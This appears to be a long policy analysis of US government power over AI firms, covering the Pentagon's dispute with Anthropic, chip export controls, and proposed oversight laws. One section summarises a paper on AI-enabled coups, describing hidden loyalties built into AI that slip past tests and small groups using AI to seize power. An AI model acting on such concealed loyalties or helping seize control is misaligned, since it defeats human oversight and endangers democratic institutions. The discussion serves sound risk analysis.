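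Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If he is right, this is the strongest fact in the government's favor, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier who can withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

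The D.C. Circuit largely agreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared this might affect work it considered authorised. The judges held that the company's motives were irrelevant under section 4713, though they did not doubt its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

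The D.C. Circuit also rejected the claim of retaliation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the court's view, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without the Pentagon retaliating, so the ban resulted from its refusal to sign the contract, not its opinions. The court accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of every system that used Claude.

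#### Anthropic's case

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the evidence contradicted the government's main reason. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what people ask it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not "trust" Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements to the press.

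Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, they had considered declaring it essential to national security. They kept negotiating with the company after the designation, and later discussed working together on Mythos. She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. She found nothing in the record to show that he had considered milder measures, as the law requires. She ruled against Anthropic on one of its broader claims, that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

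Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought "manipulate" in section 4713 should mean something deceptive or hostile, like the words around it. She warned that on the majority's reading, the government could exclude any contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

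#### Was it punishment?

The wording of the two statutes explains why the courts could reach different results, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. The breadth of the February orders is the best evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. To settle a contract dispute, the Pentagon only had to find another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. It did not need to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or a contractor from buying it for work unrelated to defence.

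The evidence is much weaker for the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, which concerned the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. A military department can reasonably prefer software without such limits, but it could have chosen it without calling an American company a security risk.

Both rulings were in force in November. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports that the California court granted a permanent injunction. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

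Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by the end of November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

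Anthropic could afford to fight the orders in court. It told the California court that they might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion. A start-up with one large government customer would have had little choice but to sign. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Institute for Progress among the organisations that filed briefs for Anthropic, so the main advocates of steering opposed this use of government power.

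### What do secret standards hide?

Officials do not publish is-informed letters, the NSA's test for frontier models or the framework for reviewing them. The Pentagon case shows why it matters whether outsiders can see the reasons for a decision. Hegseth told Anthropic in a letter that it was a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic saw the documents behind that conclusion only after it sued. The documents offered little support for it, and the memo giving the reasons was dated three days after the public announcement.

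No court examined the reasons for the June order in the same way, because the government lifted it before a judge could rule. Just Security noted that some people suspected a link with the Pentagon dispute, and that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what threat it was addressing. Secrecy therefore also hurts officials who act for good reasons, since they cannot prove it. More broadly, Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a law written for AI, the government has to stretch export controls and supply-chain designations to fit, and companies cannot predict how it will intervene.

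Some secrecy is necessary, because a test built on unrepaired software flaws would help attackers if the NSA published it. But this does not justify hiding the procedure, including who can ask for a review, how long it may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. There is no public evidence that officials have applied a secret standard more leniently to a friendly company, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

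### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The *New York Times* reported allegations that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

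Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, urged Lutnick to investigate, as Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reported. BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

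On 15 November, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings and leaving Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips abroad. The next day, BIS announced its rule on rented chips and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. This suggests that the Treasury and the White House had overruled Commerce, though there is no public record of an argument between them. A day later, Commerce and Justice issued their statement praising Lutnick's "excellent work" on the Megaspeed investigation.

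The delay may have had an innocent explanation, since the Justice Department had taken over a criminal investigation and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. But the need for secrecy does not explain it, because Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Blacklisting Megaspeed earlier would also have made it harder for the company to buy chips from other sellers.

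One of two personal connections that have made people more suspicious involves Lutnick. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* summarises a *New York Times* report alleging that he tried to weaken the limits on AI chip sales to China. It says the company behind a planned Malaysian data centre, which is expected to serve a Chinese technology giant, is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. This is a serious conflict of interest if the report is right, but it does not prove that the connection changed any decision.

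The other concerns Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer under investigation for suspected violations of export controls. *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, published by Business Today, points out that the joint statement announced no charges against the company. The case raises questions about how carefully Nvidia checked its customer, but it does not show that Nvidia had any hold over its regulator.

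The dispute also shows that a single department does not always make the final decision. Senators from both parties pressed the Commerce Department to act, and other parts of the executive branch appear to have forced a stricter rule. But the public learned about much of this from leaks, more than a year after the inspection.

### The government as shareholder

In August 2025, Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, because of his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later, the government agreed to take roughly 10 percent of Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in federal support that it had already awarded to the company but not yet handed over. The government received no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most questions. That December, the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing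 light sources for chipmaking machines, in return for shares.

The government's stake in Intel lets taxpayers share the profits if public support succeeds, and Intel is one of very few companies that might make advanced chips in the United States at scale. But the Commerce Department now has a financial interest in Intel while licensing the exports of both Intel and rivals such as Nvidia and AMD. The licences that give the government a share of Nvidia's sales in China create a similar conflict, because the government loses revenue when officials refuse a sale on security grounds.

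There is no public evidence that BIS has favoured Intel. The sequence of events in August 2025 is more troubling than the size of the stake, because a company cannot easily refuse the president shares while he is attacking its chief executive.

### Do these policies serve the largest companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these levers do concentrate power without accountability. In its view, the idea of an AI race with China helps companies win government support and avoid regulation, because they can present any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest. The industry used this argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Since then, AI Now says, the government has gone beyond deregulation to investment, subsidies and export controls that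 help the dominant companies. The institute also points to industry figures in important policy jobs, such as Michael Kratsios, who came to the White House from the AI company Scale AI, and the investor David Sacks.

This criticism partly applies to the November chip rule, because its exemption for American-owned data centres favours large American cloud companies. Public money is less concerning when it goes to volunteers who maintain open-source software, but plans that rely on commercial AI models also bring those companies customers.

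AI Now acknowledges that export controls have angered Nvidia and Oracle by closing off foreign markets. Capture by the AI industry is even harder to reconcile with the government's treatment of Anthropic, a leading AI company that it cut off twice in four months. The evidence better fits a pattern in which companies compete for the favour of a few officials and the losers can suffer badly. Companies competing this way have good reason to avoid criticising the government, whether or not it does what the industry wants.

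### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over even an established democracy. Their argument has five steps:

1. Today, nobody can seize power or keep it alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. AI systems that can do the work of these people would remove the need for their cooperation.
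3. Whoever controls such systems can decide whom they obey. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the system might later control weapons.
4. A group with exclusive access to the strongest models could also use many copies of them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. Opponents with weaker models could not keep up.
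5. The group could then take control of the armed forces, build a force of its own, or dismantle courts and elections step by step.

The first step of the argument has historical support. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. The other steps depend on AI that is much more capable and widely used in government than today's. Armies still rely on people and are slow to test and buy new equipment. Commanders might also refuse to install systems controlled by one politician.

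The risk depends mainly on how far ahead one group could get. In 2026, several companies had models of similar ability, and open-weight models were only months behind, so exclusive access to the most capable AI would not have lasted long. Davidson and his co-authors worry that this could change once AI automates AI research, because the leading project could then improve much faster than its rivals. A government that merged the leading projects, or kept their best models for itself, would make a large lead more likely.

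The early access that the June 2026 order offers the government is far from this scenario, because the developer keeps its own copy of the model. The Pentagon dispute is more relevant, because surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the tools that would let a ruler govern without human cooperation. A company that refuses to supply them acts as a check, like a soldier who refuses an order. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government can exclude a company for that refusal. But the paper also warns about the heads of AI companies, so it doesn't support relying on a company's veto alone.

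### Is private control any better?

Company executives have already made many of these choices, with even less public accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI alone decided who received their best hacking models first, and voters could not remove Amodei or Sam Altman for choosing badly. Anthropic's two prohibitions may be wise, but another company could set limits that most Americans would oppose. Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" should not direct the armed forces therefore has merit, whatever one thinks of his methods.

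Voters can remove a government, and in November 2026 they gave the opposition both chambers of Congress. Other checks had already worked by then. Lin suspended the February orders within a month, and members of both parties questioned the June order while it was still in force.

These checks do constrain the government, but they work slowly and depend on information. Voters cannot punish the misuse of a test they have never seen, and elections also turn on many other issues. A government also has powers that a company lacks. Customers who dislike Anthropic's terms can buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon could, but Anthropic cannot switch to another regulator if it dislikes the Commerce Department's rules.

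Security officials also need to act quickly and sometimes secretly. If a model could help criminals break into hospitals, a public comment period would give them weeks to try. The D.C. Circuit gave this concern great weight in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during a war. It contrasted the military's needs with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before they explain themselves, but not to excuse them from explaining afterwards. Claims of urgency need checking, too. Hegseth said Claude was too dangerous for the government to wait for a normal procedure, yet he required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

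Finally, spreading control widely also carries risks. Each additional company with a powerful model is another target for thieves, and a single careless company can release what all the others have held back. This is a reason to limit the most dangerous models to a few companies. But one official need not decide which companies those are, because the power to approve, review and reverse that decision can be divided.

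## What would make the levers answerable?

Congress could let officials restrict a dangerous model within hours and still make them justify the decision soon afterwards. The most promising way to do this is to combine a published standard, an automatic end date and a hearing before a judge who can read classified evidence. As of early December 2026, no federal law required all three before the government could keep a model offline. Several bills would give officials new powers over models, while the leading chip bills would mostly bind companies or take choices away from the Commerce Department.

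A safeguard has to allow fast action in an emergency, protect secrets, and make it harder for officials to reward friends or punish critics. The main designs meet these requirements unevenly.

| Safeguard | Speed in an emergency | Protection of secrets | Resistance to favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | No delay, if they exist beforehand | Good, if the test questions stay secret | Strong, because rivals can compare their treatment |
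| Independent technical assessment | Too slow before a restriction, feasible soon after | Needs testers with security clearances | Good, if neither side picks the tester |
| Time limit with renewal | No delay | Good | Weak, if the same official can renew |
| Court review | No delay, if it follows the restriction | Good, with closed hearings | Strong, if the company can answer the evidence |
| Reports to Congress | No delay | Good, with a classified section | Moderate, because Congress may not act |
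| Body outside any one department | Depends on who can act alone | More people learn the secrets | Moderate, because presidents can press it |

### Amodei's proposal

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government stop dangerous releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models with aircraft, which must pass safety tests. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

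In the framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) describes how this might work. An agency could act on only four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards in place.

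The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In one version, it would have to ask a court for these remedies. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a restriction first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Anthropic offers these protections as options, so Congress could adopt the power to block models without the protections.

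The equal-treatment rule would have answered the main complaint about the June order. Commerce would have had to explain why it left other models online if they could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. However, the four grounds might have been too narrow for an emergency. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak after the launch, and under the framework the agency would have had to wait for the developer or an evaluator to confirm the danger before acting, whatever its own view.

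Anthropic would be a regulated party and has a commercial interest in the details. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei also supports tighter chip controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But the equal-treatment rule and the court hearing would also protect Anthropic's rivals, so Congress can judge both measures on their merits.

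### The bills on frontier models

Rozenshtein argued after the June order that Congress should write standards and a defined process for restricting models. The main bills so far are clearer about the power than about the process. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes four of them:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
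- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.
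- The SAFE AI Act, which Democratic Senator Mark Warner proposed in July, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a much firmer legal basis than Lutnick had in June, and would let him stop American users too. It would also let him act quickly. But one political appointee would still make the initial decision, so the Act's resistance to favouritism would depend on how soon an emergency order expires and how easily the company can challenge it.

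A draft that Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan would have required audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would also have barred states for three years from regulating model development. In November, Lau and colleagues cited a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

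None of these proposals was law in early December, and any bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so a law restricting his officials is unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans want it or he accepts it as part of a larger bill.

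### Testing the model

The government can publish a standard without revealing the test. For example, Congress could allow a model to be restricted only if, with its safeguards on, it gives users much more help with a serious attack than models already available. The NSA could keep its test questions secret, and a second group of cleared testers could check the result. Secret questions would also make it harder for developers to aim just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips.

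Congress could let officials impose a restriction immediately but require an independent test within two weeks to keep it in place. Requiring the test first would be too slow if a jailbreak were as serious as the administration feared in June. Testing afterward could still be quick, since British and American government testers produced preliminary results on Kimi K3 the same month Moonshot released it.

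Amodei's aviation comparison also shows how testing can lose its independence. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Anthropic's framework would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and it suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in the most serious cases. But its basic rule only requires the developer to hire a qualified evaluator, so the developer would normally choose and pay its own unless Congress added random assignment and a common fund to pay evaluators.

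### Deadlines and judges

A time limit does little if the official who imposed a restriction can renew it alone. For example, after the law behind export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. A better rule would let one official impose a restriction but require someone else, such as a judge, to approve any renewal.

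Congress has created one court that works this way. Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reviewed classified requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice picks its members from sitting federal judges. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. Under a similar rule, Lutnick would have had to defend the Fable order by 19 June, 11 days before he lifted it.

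The surveillance court's main weakness is that it usually hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012, it approved more than 33,000 requests and refused 11. That ratio exaggerates the judges' leniency, because they often made the government change a request before approving it. But from 2006 they let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls, under a secret reading of the law. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the programme.

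In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's requests to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges had relied on officials to disclose facts that weakened the government's case.

A court for AI restrictions would have an advantage here because the developer would know about the order and could answer the government's evidence. The developer's lawyers would need security clearances, which a start-up might not be able to arrange in a week. Congress could give the court a standing group of cleared lawyers and engineers to argue for such companies. Congress would also have to let the judges decide whether the evidence supports the restriction, since ECRA now exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review.

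### Reports to Congress

Congress can already get some of the information it needs. ECRA lets the leaders of the responsible committees ask BIS for confidential licensing records. On 19 November 2026, Republican committee chair Brian Mast released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, the approved chips would equal more than 40 percent of China's AI computing power in 2025, based on Epoch's estimates. The public learned of these approvals more than six months after Commerce granted them, and only because Mast chose to release the records.

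Automatic reports would depend less on one committee chair's interest. The China AI Power Report Act, one of several bills described in The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, would require yearly assessments of China's AI for three years, with a classified section if necessary. But its reports would cover China's capabilities, not how American officials use their powers. A similar requirement that officials give a committee their reasons for every is-informed letter within a few days would address the June order more directly.

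The White House can also slow the flow of information to Congress. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and work with it on their answers, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Several leading AI companies are federal contractors.

#### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The strongest precedent for congressional oversight of a secret technology dates from 1946, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, to run the nuclear programme, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise it. The committee had nine members from each chamber and its own expert staff. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and the committee could write nuclear legislation itself.

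With this access, committee members visited European bases in 1960 and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons with little to prevent unauthorised use. Their warnings helped persuade President Kennedy to order locks on the weapons in 1962.

The committee was much less sceptical of the industry. Its members became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power, and colleagues who had not seen the secrets found it hard to challenge them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

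Senator Chris Van Hollen has backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view on the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because they want to keep their own jurisdiction. If Congress creates a panel, it could limit how long members serve and give other committees access to the same records, to keep a small group from becoming the industry's sponsor.

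### Bodies outside a single department

The AEC was independent of the military and the ordinary departments, but this did not make it impartial. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split these jobs between two agencies in 1974. It also assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger. Congress apologised to them in 1990 and provided compensation. In 1954, the AEC revoked the security clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government concluded in 2022 that the AEC had broken its own rules when it did this.

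An AI agency should therefore not also be responsible for selling American AI abroad, as the Commerce Department is now. Fixed terms for the agency's members would help only if presidents respected those terms, and Trump has dismissed members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, spreads decisions across departments instead. Its members share intelligence and normally decide by consensus. CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. Companies often withdraw and refile, which restarts the review period. CFIUS began examining the Chinese company ByteDance's ownership of TikTok in 2019, and the matter was still unresolved when Congress passed a law about it in 2024.

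CFIUS did not keep politics out of the decision either. In December 2024, its members could not agree on whether the Japanese company Nippon Steel should be allowed to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden, who had opposed the sale during the election campaign, blocked it. Trump approved it in June 2025 after getting a "golden share" that lets the president veto some of the company's decisions.

The courts have corrected one weakness in the CFIUS process. The government ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon without telling it why. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. CFIUS can still withhold classified evidence, and courts cannot review the president's judgement that a deal threatens national security.

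#### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration's own answer is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) lists what they promised:

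- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that gain unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work.

The Accord applies only to companies, and nobody can use it to challenge a government restriction. Its auditors would examine whether a company's controls work, but they could not stop a release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

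The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has even less defined power. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the announcement gave it no stated authority and no role in enforcing the Accord. Its job is to coordinate federal policy, deal with companies and other groups, and report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027. It cannot by itself require a developer to do anything, though its leaders have powers in their other jobs.

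The Force brings several agencies together, but all four of its leaders serve in the administration, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

The Justice Department has set up a task force to be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. That may prevent duplicate cases, but it also lets political appointees learn about cases early. Neither group would provide an independent check on a decision by the president.

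### The chip bills

Supporters hope to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions that the House and a Senate committee had approved by mid-October. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text at the end of November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

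Congress could make export controls more answerable by opening them to more public comment and court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for notice, comment and judicial review. Congress could narrow that exemption, with exceptions for urgent or classified matters. It could also require the Commerce Department to report regularly on whether its chip controls are achieving their stated aims. For research funding, Congress could attach similar reporting requirements to the money it appropriates.

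| Bill | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Originally, review by Congress of chip sales to China and other adversaries; now a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them | A House committee approved the original in January; supporters want the new text in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location verification for exported chips, and reports to BIS when chips go astray | Supporters want it in the defence bill |
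| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come before buyers in China and other embargoed countries | The Senate passed it in its 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it; not law |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate and went to the House |
| BIS STRENGTH Act | Up to 25 outside specialists at BIS at a time | Before both chambers |

The original AI OVERWATCH Act would have done most to make officials answerable. It borrowed from the law on arms sales, under which the government notifies Congress of a large sale and Congress can pass a resolution to stop it. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Notification would still have revealed the 2026 approvals much sooner.

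The new version would instead remove officials' discretion over the best chips. Neither lobbying by Nvidia nor a trade deal could then lead to a licence unless Congress changed the law. The drawback is less flexibility, which matters because a chip that is dangerous to sell today may be ordinary in three years.

The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act would constrain chip sellers more than government officials. BIS's conditions for H200 sales already give American orders some protection. Putting that protection into law would make it harder to remove, though the largest American buyers would benefit most.

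A whistleblower programme could help with cases like Megaspeed. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and the whistleblower could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines. Officials could still delay a decision after opening the case, so a deadline for reporting the outcome to Congress would also be useful.

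### Sharing control with allies

The most ambitious alternative is to give other governments a say. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also build the most powerful models together, with companies as partners. He expects countries to join mainly for access to chips, and thinks the institutions could take years or decades to build.

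Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the plan as he describes it would not stop Washington from cutting off an ally. American officials understand the fear of a shutdown. A June memorandum quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* directs national security agencies to make sure no company can disable AI their people depend on. Lutnick's order cut off allied hospitals and utilities a week later.

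Shared control would make favouritism by one government much harder, but it would also be slower and make secrets harder to keep. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, which they still supervise jointly. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build its bomb. A joint AI project would similarly give more people access to the model weights.

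In an emergency, one government could have the power to suspend access for a few days, but the others would have to agree to any extension. The United States has little reason to accept such a limit while it controls most of the chips. But allied governments have some bargaining power because American export controls depend on their cooperation.

### Would licensing favour large firms?

Critics of licensing argue that small companies cannot afford the lawyers, testers and delays that large ones can. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, accept that heavy-handed rules can entrench established companies. But they point out that China requires a security assessment before public release, and that more than 700 generative AI models had completed it by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that review can coexist with many developers.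 It is weaker evidence that review is fair, since China's reviews also enforce political censorship.

Anthropic's framework tries to spare small companies. It covers a developer only if its models need more than 10^25 training calculations and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up below these limits would need no approval. The difficulty is that the limits will miss more dangerous models as training becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, two years later a developer could match a 10^25 model with:

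10^25 ÷ 2.8² ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 calculations

Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that Congress might later use a threshold based on capabilities. That would cover small developers of dangerous models, so the government might have to pay for their tests.

Anthropic would make penalties rise with global revenue, which is fairer to smaller companies and harder for the largest to ignore. A fixed fine of $1 million a day would take about 73 percent of daily revenue from a company earning $500 million a year, but less than 1 percent from one earning $50 billion.

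The present system also favours large companies. They saw the government's review framework before start-ups could, and they can lobby for individual decisions. A licensing law with public criteria, a high threshold and free testing for small developers would probably favour them less than unpublished rules do. If the law lacked those features, critics would be right that it favours large companies.
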